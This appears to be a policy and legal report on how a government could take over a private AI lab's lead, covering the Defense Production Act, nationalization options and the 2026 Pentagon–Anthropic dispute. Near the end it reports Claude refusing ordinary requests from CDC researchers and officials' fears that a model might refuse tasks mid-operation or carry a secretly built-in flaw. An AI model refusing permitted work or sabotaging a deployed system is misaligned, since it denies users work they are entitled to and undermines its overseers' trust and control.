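# How a government could take over a private AI lab's lead: compulsion, nationalization and merger

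## What a lab's lead consists of and what it means for a state to take it over

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks in many fields. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A lab's lead over a rival is best measured as the number of months the rival would need to match what the lab can do now. The lab's government may want that lead for the country, or may think it too dangerous to leave in private hands. It could then order the company to serve the state first, put its work under secrecy rules, buy shares in it, nationalize it (transfer the company or its assets to state ownership) or merge it with its competitors.

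Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said it might be better if a government project built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Futurism reported that he did not think this likely on the current trajectory.

### The parts of a lead

The most portable part of a lab's lead is its model weights, the numbers it adjusts during training until the model gives good answers. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive, so a government could copy them in an afternoon and leave the lab with the original. But the weights reflect only what the lab could do when training stopped, so the lead of anyone who can't train the next model shrinks every month.

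Computing hardware is hard to move, and other companies own much of what a lab uses. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) gives two of the larger contracts: at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. A government can buy time on these machines or order their owners to provide it. But if it took over only Anthropic, it would acquire the contracts and the obligation to pay for them, and would still have to deal with the firms that own the data centers. An American order also couldn't produce more chips quickly,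 because most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity is in Taiwan.

Unpublished methods are harder to obtain. They include the mix of training data, techniques for keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks, and a long list of failed experiments. Officials can demand the code and documents, but not the judgment of the people who wrote them. That judgment matters because training runs can fail. Anthropic warned its investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed," as Financial Express noted.

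A lab's staff can leave. Researchers who were worried about OpenAI's approach to safety left and founded Anthropic as a competitor in 2021. The two companies have been nearly level since, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic now employs about 5,300 people, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus. Its stock market listing was likely to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, so many current staff could afford to resign. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI already want to stop training new models, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. It is unclear whether they would stay if a government took over.

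A government can copy a lab's stored text, code and usage records, just as it can copy the model's weights. But customers, like staff, can leave, and the lab would then stop getting new evidence of what they ask for and where the model fails them.

Customers also pay for the next model. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, WGCU reported, and thezvi puts its cash and short-term investments at the end of June at more than $131 billion. A government could replace that money, but it would have to do so promptly if customers left, because they mostly pay by use while many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this mismatch among the company's risks.

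A government can take the weights and the stored data by force, but these are the parts of a lab's lead that lose their value soonest. To renew the lead, the government needs researchers, chip suppliers, and either paying customers or a large budget.

### Three questions about control

Commentators use "nationalization" for anything from buying a small stake in a company to seizing it. This report instead uses "absorption" to mean that control of a lab's lead passes from the company to the state, whoever owns the shares. Readers can judge how far absorption has gone by asking three questions.

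1. Who decides what the lab trains and releases?
2. Who holds the weights?
3. Who pays for the work, and who profits from it?

Absorption depends on the first two answers, and the third may stay the same while those two change. The decision about the next model matters most, because it determines whether the lead continues. Possession of the weights matters in a dispute, because a company with the only copy can refuse or stall, whereas a government with its own copy can keep running the model without the company's permission.

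Norwood, an invented American lab, is six months ahead of its nearest rival. It rents its chips, belongs to private shareholders and earns its income from subscriptions. The table lists forms of state control over the lab, from what people usually regard as the mildest to the strongest.

| Form of control | What the government does | Who decides on training and release | Who holds the weights | Who pays and profits |
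|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Orders a product and goes to the front of the line | Norwood, with the capacity left over | Norwood | The government pays for its order; shareholders keep the profit |
| Imposed contract terms | Makes its business, or Norwood's access to other buyers, depend on conditions | Norwood, within limits that officials wrote | Norwood, perhaps with a copy on government machines | The government pays as a customer; shareholders keep the profit |
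| Secrecy rules | Classifies the work and decides who may see it | Norwood proposes; officials can stop a release | Norwood, at approved sites | Shareholders, minus the sales that secrecy forbids |
| Minority share | Buys or receives stock | Norwood, unless the share carries a veto | Norwood | The government takes a slice of gains and losses |
| Temporary possession | Puts its own official in charge during an emergency | The government | The government, for the duration | Shareholders keep title and may claim compensation |
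| Full ownership | Buys or takes the whole company | The government, or managers it appoints | The government | The government |
| Merged project | Pools Norwood's staff, chips and models with those of its rivals | A director who answers to the government | The project | Mostly the government; the firms may keep commercial rights |

The mild forms can affect a lab more than they appear to. In the United States, priority orders come mainly from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense. Any chips Norwood uses for a government job under such an order are unavailable for its next training run. If the military is a large enough customer, the conditions of use in its contracts will also influence which requests Norwood trains its models to refuse.

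Secrecy rules seem to deserve a higher rank than they usually get. Suppose officials classify Norwood's newest model. The shareholders still own it and Norwood's engineers still run it, but Norwood cannot sell it or describe it to investors, and an engineer without a clearance cannot work on it. The state can now veto releases and has a say over staff, without buying any shares. If it had instead bought 5 percent of the ordinary stock, it would collect 5 percent of any dividend, and the other shareholders could outvote it.

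Full ownership may also give a government less control than it seems to. A government that buys Norwood and leaves the old managers alone could have less say over the next model than a secrecy official would. States have long owned weapons plants that private contractors run, and the state's control over those plants depends on the contract. The merged project goes further than the rest in one respect. It ends Norwood's lead over its domestic rivals, since they now work on the same project, and leaves only the lead over foreign labs.

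### Control without ownership, and ownership without control

Companies already separate votes from profits among their private investors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, a single Class F share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. The founders' economic stake is about 10 percent, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). An independent trust elects a majority of the directors through another class of stock that also carries no claim on profits. Some large business partners hold stock with a claim on profits but no vote.

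If a government bought every Anthropic share that carries a claim on profits, at about the $1.3 trillion the company was worth after its first day of trading, it would receive all the profits but have less than half the votes on general matters. The trust would still choose most of the board. After the founders leave, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, a device that companies once favored against hostile takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. These defenses work against a buyer but would do little against a government acting under a federal statute, which a company's charter cannot override.

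Two heads of labs have in effect proposed state control and state ownership separately. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that the government should have the authority to block training or releases, Ya Libnan reported. That would give the state part of the decision about what to train and release, without changing who owns the lab. Sam Altman of OpenAI has floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give the government a 5 percent stake, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, which cites the Financial Times. On its own, a stake of that size would give the public some of the gains but leave the companies in charge. Amodei's proposal would therefore go much further toward a state takeover, though Altman's sounds more like nationalization.

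The terms of a government's share in a company matter more than the size of the share. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for publicly held nonvoting shares, which would pass AI profits on to citizens, and for golden shares, which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. The U.S. government has taken an ordinary stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, and it holds a golden share in U.S. Steel that lets it block some corporate decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

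### Soft nationalization

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), from the AI research group Convergence Analysis, was an early attempt to describe the options between regulation and seizure. Cheng and Katzke argued that national security worries would push the US government to take control of frontier AI step by step. They called this soft nationalization, meaning growing state control through contracts, rules, vetoes and minority shares, without a transfer of ownership. They expected officials to combine these measures as needed and to turn to total nationalization only as a last resort. They thought a new Manhattan Project, modeled on the American atomic bomb program, was unrealistic for an industry that they said had more than $1 trillion in private funding. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had forecast something much closer to such a project.

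The argument in *Soft Nationalization* depends on what the government wants. According to the discussion under the paper, the government probably cares only about certain kinds of control. If officials want a say over cyberattack tools, weapons work and China's access, they gain little by also owning a chatbot business. This seems right if concern builds slowly, but it is less convincing if concern rises suddenly, because a government that adds controls one at a time needs time to see whether each has worked.

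Measures such as subsidies and export controls make it easier for a state to take control of a lab later, but it is better not to call them nationalization, because a subsidy, for example, can leave the company with both the weights and the decision about what to train. Some sources use the term more broadly. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchases among the beginnings of nationalization, and concludes that it has already begun. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* likewise places the United States on the soft path to nationalization, partly because of President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

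By that stricter standard, the United States had taken over little of its labs' lead by early December 2026. The state still does not own the leading labs, although some now trade on the stock market. SpaceX listed in June and Anthropic on November 19, and OpenAI may follow in 2027. CBS News cites a count of 41 companies in which the federal government has taken stakes during Trump's second term, and none of the six it describes is a frontier lab. The companies also still largely control training decisions. Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, and Ya Libnan reported no new law requiring the delay.

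### Why a fast takeoff raises the stakes

If AI improved slowly, it would matter less who controlled the leading lab, because rivals would soon catch up. Leads have been short so far. In thezvi's judgment, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, then had the best product again with Opus 5.5. A government that took over the leading lab in August might no longer have controlled the leader by October.

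A fast takeoff, a period in which AI improves very quickly, would change this. The most plausible cause is AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors, which labs are trying to bring about. As thezvi reads the prospectus, "closing the loop" in this way is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

Suppose Norwood keeps its six-month lead and its models make its research ten times faster, so that six months of work yields what used to take five years. A rival six months behind is then up to five years behind at the old pace, and further behind if its own models never speed up its research as much. While Norwood is an ordinary company, customers and governments abroad share part of this advantage because they can buy access to its models. If the state decides who gets access, it can turn the company's advantage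 into a national one by keeping the newest models for its own army, intelligence services and industries.

In a modest example from November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, Ya Libnan reported. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Cryptographers could start to respond because the company made it public, whereas a state in control of the lab might have kept it secret.

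Control over timing could matter even more than control over access. Amodei has proposed making labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If a foreign rival did not wait, Norwood could lose a third to a half of its six-month lead in a single round. Without needing to own any shares, a government that could impose this wait, or lift it for a lab of its choosing, would have a large influence on how fast the takeoff went and who stayed ahead.

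## What the Defense Production Act can compel an AI company to do

The Defense Production Act authorizes priority orders, but it also gives the president a much broader power to allocate services and facilities on conditions the president sets. Officials have hardly used that power since the Korean War, so it is uncertain how much of a lab's lead a government could take over with it.

### What each title allows

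Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War. It began with seven titles and now has three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Title I contains the act's powers of compulsion. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) separates two functions of Title I's main clause, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a). The first is priority, which requires a company to perform a defense contract before its other contracts. The second is compelled contracting and allocation, which lets the president require a company to accept a contract it is capable of performing, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense.

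Title III authorizes the government to offer loans, loan guarantees, grants and purchase commitments to companies that expand production for defense. It could help Norwood pay for a data center, but Norwood could turn the money down. In October 2026 President Trump invoked the Act's financial incentives for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Past administrations have used the Act for missiles and baby formula. Colin Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. If he is right about how broadly "national defense" is now interpreted, a lab could hardly escape an order by arguing that AI falls outside it.

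Title VII lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden relied on it in his 2023 executive order on AI, which made developers report on their training runs, safety tests, and how they held and protected their model weights. The order did not require them to hand over the weights. Trump has since rescinded it, but Rozenshtein thinks the precedent makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, though it does not make every demand under Title I lawful. Title VII also covers voluntary agreements between companies, which Trump used for munitions in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

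### How a rated order works

A rated order is a purchase order that carries a priority rating. Presidents have delegated the power to issue these orders to several departments, and most orders follow the Commerce Department's rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. A Pentagon contracting officer buying software, for example, writes a rating and a delivery date on the order. The rating is either DO or the higher DX. The supplier must fill DX orders before DO orders, and both before its unrated business. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers for anything it needs to fill the order, so one order can change the schedules of companies that have never dealt with the Pentagon. Defense officials regularly buy software and IT services this way, and Rozenshtein regards the priority power as well established.

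A company can still refuse some rated orders under the Commerce Department's regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13. It must reject a delivery date it cannot meet and offer the earliest date it can. It may refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale or payment, or an order for an item or service it does not normally provide. It may also refuse to supply an item that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. This last exception could matter a great deal to a lab, because its best model is often unreleased. If Norwood runs a new model only internally, it has a good argument for refusing an order for access.

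But the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order even when these optional grounds for refusal apply. The grounds therefore protect Norwood from an overreaching contracting officer, but much less from a president who wants the model. Norwood would then have to argue that the statute does not authorize the order.

Anyone who willfully disobeys an order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large lab. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $10,000 in revenue about every ten seconds. Executives would worry more about prison. The Act also lets the government ask a federal court to enforce an order. If the court did so, a company that kept refusing would be defying a judge as well.

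Under 50 U.S.C. 4557, nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Suppose Norwood has promised a bank a fixed amount of computing capacity but must use that capacity to fill a rated order instead. The bank cannot recover its losses from Norwood. Obeying is therefore the safer choice for a lab, even when its lawyers doubt that the order is legal.

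### A rated order for 30 units of computing

Suppose Norwood has 100 units of computing capacity. It uses 60 to serve customers and 40 to train its next model, which will take three months at that rate, or 120 unit-months of work. The Pentagon then places a rated order for access to Norwood's current model at the normal price. Filling the order will take 30 units. Norwood cannot get more chips at short notice, so it has to take those units from its customers or its training run.

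| Where Norwood finds the 30 units | Left for customers | Left for training | Time to train the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from customers | 30 | 40 | 3 months |
| Half from each | 45 | 25 | 4.8 months |
| All from training | 60 | 10 | 12 months |

If customers bear the whole burden, they lose half of their capacity. They would get slower answers or tighter limits on use, and some would move to a rival. Norwood would lose little money at first, because the Pentagon pays for what it takes. But Norwood is not allowed to charge the Pentagon more than it would charge for a comparable unrated order, and it would have no easy way to win back the customers who left.

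Norwood could spare its customers by taking everything from training, but that would delay its next model by nine months, and its lead over its nearest rival is only six months.

The company keeps control in all three cases. The Pentagon receives answers from the model, like any other customer. The weights stay where Norwood keeps them, and Norwood's managers decide what to train next and which row of the table to choose. A rated order can therefore cause a lab to lose its lead without giving that lead to the state. An administration that wanted the lead for the country would have reason to keep its orders small or help the lab find more chips.

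The rating itself could provide some of that help. Norwood rents its hardware and would have to use rated orders to get any extra capacity it needed for the Pentagon's job. The data center's owner would then have to serve Norwood ahead of its unrated customers, which could slow down Norwood's competitors if they rent from the same data center.

### An allocation order with conditions

The government can also use its allocation power to issue three kinds of order under the Commerce Department's rules. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it. An allotment sets the maximum quantity of a resource that a company may use for a particular purpose.

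An allotment could limit Norwood to 20 units for training, so its next model would take six months instead of three. Norwood would still hold the weights and design the model, but an official would have decided how soon it could be finished. Timing is part of the decision about training, the one that matters most for absorption. Officials could also attach conditions to a set-aside of 30 units. For example, they could allow only certain agencies to use the newest model on those units, or waive Norwood's usual restrictions on use.

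The text of 4511(a) does not plainly rule this out. The main limit is in the next subsection, which lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. But the president makes those findings, and it is uncertain whether access to an AI model counts as a material. An order to one lab also might not amount to controlling "general distribution."

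During the Korean War, officials rationed aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used the broader powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented how rarely officials have used the allocation power since Korea. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that its broad wording is the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching." All these precedents concern goods that already existed. Limiting how much computing a company may use for its own research would be a bigger step, and a court would have little past practice to compare it with.

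### The same model without usage limits

Rozenshtein wrote his analysis in February 2026, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein pointed out that the government might be demanding either Claude as it was, without the contract's restrictions, or a version retrained to remove its safety restrictions.

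The law might treat these demands differently because it is unclear whether the Act can force a company to supply something it does not already make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it can. Baker thinks the text does not grant this power, and that Congress should have granted it clearly if it wanted to. The regulation on refusals partly supports him, since by default a company may decline to supply an item it does not offer.

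The major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that ambiguous text gives officials a vast power, also favors the narrower reading. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. A lab could argue that control over how AI companies build their products is at least as large a power. The government would reply that Congress wrote the Act so that presidents could direct private industry. This reply is strong when officials want priority access to an existing product, and gets weaker the further their demands go beyond that.

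The government and Anthropic would argue about whether Claude without the contract restrictions is a new product. The government would say it is not, since the weights and capabilities stay the same and only the terms of sale change. It could then rely on its priority power. Anthropic would answer that a supplier may refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, and the Commerce Department would have to direct it to accept the order anyway. The government could also avoid this dispute by using the allocation power, which expressly covers conditions.

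Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. This argument depends on the company's record, because a lab that had once given an intelligence agency an unrestricted version could hardly tell a court that no such product existed. A lab that wants to keep its restrictions therefore has a legal as well as a commercial reason to make no exceptions.

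Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI systems, thinks neither side is certain to win. Rozenshtein agrees the question is open but thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government. That seems right, because the clause authorizes "conditions", and a lab would have to persuade a judge that the word does not cover conditions of use.

Even if the government won the right to remove the ban on surveillance from the contract, the model might still refuse some surveillance tasks, because changing the contract would not change how its developers had trained it. The government would then have a lawful claim to a product that would not perform some of the tasks it wanted, and would have to decide whether to demand a different one.

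### A retrained model

A demand for retraining is harder to defend, because a model with different weights and different behavior looks much more like a new product. The government could argue that retraining is a service under the Act, which defines services to include the development of critical technology items. Rozenshtein thinks the courts might not accept this argument, given the major questions doctrine.

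He compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders to fill gaps in procedure. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused because the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to grant. The comparison only partly helps a lab, because Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to let presidents compel companies, so the government would have a stronger position than the FBI did. But a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its product.

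A lab could also invoke the First Amendment. It would argue that training a model to refuse some requests is an editorial choice, and that an order to remove the refusals forces the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some choices about what an algorithm shows to users are protected expression. Several justices doubted how far that principle extends, and legal scholars disagree about whether it covers training AI models. The argument is probably weakest for models that do mostly technical work, because refusing to operate a drone is less like an editor's decision than refusing to discuss a political subject is.

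Even if the government won, a court order would not guarantee a good model. Norwood's engineers would have to retrain the model without damaging its other abilities, and an outside official could not easily tell whether a poor result came from bad luck or the engineers' reluctance. If the government instead demanded the existing model, officials could at least check that they had received what other customers get.

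These disputes may never reach a final judgment. Bullock expects a company that receives an order to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and to ask immediately for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. A president may also get what he wants without issuing an order. Baker has observed that just having such a power can give officials enough leverage to reach an agreement. Legal uncertainty adds to this leverage, since a lab's directors must weigh the chance of losing in court against what they would give up in a compromise.

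### What the Act does not reach

The priority clause in Title I excludes contracts of employment. The president can make Norwood fill an order, but he can't use the clause to make Norwood's researchers stay and work on it. They could resign the next day, taking with them the judgment the lab needs for its next model. This limit matters a lot if the government wants to take over the lab's lead, but much less if it only wants to use the current model.

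The law does not allow the president to make personnel changes at a private company either, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had considered using the Act as leverage to get Jensen Huang reinstated as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. One unnamed official said the government could use the law to make Nvidia do more military work, at the expense of its profits. The Post cited three people familiar with the discussions, but the Pentagon denied that they took place (Cook 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The reported plan would have been feasible, because officials can use the Act's power over production to press a company for changes that the Act doesn't let them order. A lab short of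 computing capacity would be easier to press than Nvidia.

The Act also no longer allows the government to seize a plant. The original Title II gave the president power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The titles on wages and prices, labor disputes, and consumer and real estate credit expired at the same time. To occupy Norwood's offices or take ownership of its weights, the government would need to use another law, and a few seizure statutes remain in force.

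The weights are a less clear case, because the government might order a copy instead of seizing the original. Norwood sells access to its model, not the weights, so it could argue that the weights are an item it does not supply. That defense seems fairly strong for a lab that has never delivered weights to anyone, but it would be weaker for a lab that had installed a model on a government network outside its control.

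### Expiry and renewal

The Act was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on December 11. Congress has always given it an end date and has renewed parts of it at least 53 times. It last lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived it until January 30, 2026, and later extended it through September 30.

The next extension came in a stopgap spending law, which Trump signed on September 2, according to the National Law Review (2026). The law extended the Defense Production Act and other programs until December 11. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the August draft of this part of the law, moved the Act's expiry from September 30 to that date. The American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* also lists the Act among the authorities the bill covered.

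If Congress misses the December deadline, the president will lose the power to issue new orders under Title I, and with it much of the leverage over a lab. The parts of the Act that do not expire include the protection from liability, the rules on voluntary agreements and the power to block certain foreign investments, according to the Congressional Research Service. A lapse can last for months, as one did from October 1990 until August 1991, through the whole Gulf War.

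One obvious way to extend the act again would be through the annual defense authorization bill, which included the extension to September. But Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain. Another short extension is possible and would leave the powers over labs unchanged.

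A longer renewal could change them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in February, would delete the words "or appropriate" from the main clause of Title I. Presidents could then issue orders under that clause only if they considered them necessary for national defense. This might help a lab whose competitors already sell the government a similar model, since officials would find it harder to argue that they needed the lab's. Courts might still defer to the president's view of what is necessary.

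The bill would also let the president control the civilian market only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, and for no more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. The time limit would be the more useful protection, because presidents declare national emergencies often and some stay in force for decades. Neither restriction would affect an ordinary rated order like the one for 30 units. The one-year limit also appears in an amendment to the defense authorization bill that the U.S. House of Representatives posted in June.

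The bill would also raise the $10,000 fine to $100,000 and let the president waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. A lab's grounds for refusing a rated order are in a regulation, so the president might be able to set them aside if AI models counted as critical technologies. The lab would then have to rely on the statute and the Constitution.

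The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 on March 4, according to *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) on wtfvote.us, a site that tracks legislation. The committee's version, which the U.S. House of Representatives printed in April, replaced the bill's entire text, so the terms may have changed since February.

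## How Washington tried to compel Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a Defense Production Act order, but the government never issued one. Instead, it barred Anthropic from military work, and in June it used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to the company's newest models. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the military dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic and set out the facts neither side contested.

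### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

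In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to remove most but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum telling officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic now needed an exception to a rule that also covered its competitors, and the Pentagon could hardly grant one without prompting other companies to ask for the same.

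Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, traded draft contract language by email from December until early March. Relations worsened over a military operation abroad. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic later gave the court identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael said an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in the operation. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about ethics or about whether Claude could do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

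### From the deadline to the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that bars or restricts a supplier in government procurement. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

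Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defense.

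Neither man mentioned the Defense Production Act in his announcement. But both expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon during the phase-out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful, without naming a statute that would let him impose them. Amodei had already offered several times to help with a handover, so the threat was never tested.

The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day as the announcements, and the Treasury and other agencies soon followed. Hegseth did not sign the formal designations until March 3. On March 4 Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

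### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon's main argument was that an elected government, not a supplier, decides which lawful operations the military carries out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over those operations. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. By this account, the dispute was about who sets the limits, since the Pentagon wanted to do neither.

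Officials also worried about reliability. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, a commander might have to wait for Anthropic's permission during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions. It objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. It also objected to autonomous weapons. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. The company further argued that giving up limits it considered essential would erode its founding purpose.

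The Pentagon has the better argument about democratic authority, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Amodei had offered to make easier, but a much weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. Parnell's assurance didn't address Anthropic's concern about surveillance that might turn out to be legal.

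Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The two limits existed only in the contract. The Pentagon already had a working model and was demanding the right to use it without conditions.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military networks through foreign suppliers. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product.

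Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Northern District of California | Blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealings and the section 3252 designation while the case continued | Preserved the position as it stood before February 27 |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the section 4713 designation | One company's financial losses did not justify judges managing military procurement during a conflict |
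| August 27 | Northern District of California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and granted a permanent injunction | Retaliation for speech; no notice or chance to respond; the designation violated section 3252 and was arbitrary |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the section 4713 designation, 2–1 | The statute does not require a bad motive; a refused contract term, not speech, prompted the designation |

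Lin based much of her August ruling on a four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat. The government later dropped this claim, because Anthropic has no access to installed models and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build a flaw into a future model, and that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company. Lin answered that officials had no specific reason to expect sabotage. She also held that section 3252 did not authorize Hegseth to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

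In California, Anthropic lost one claim that matters for other labs. Lin rejected its argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier. A president who had quietly told agencies to buy from a competitor would have had a much stronger legal position.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, whatever its motives. RedState reported that he accepted those motives were noble. The majority also found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).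 The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

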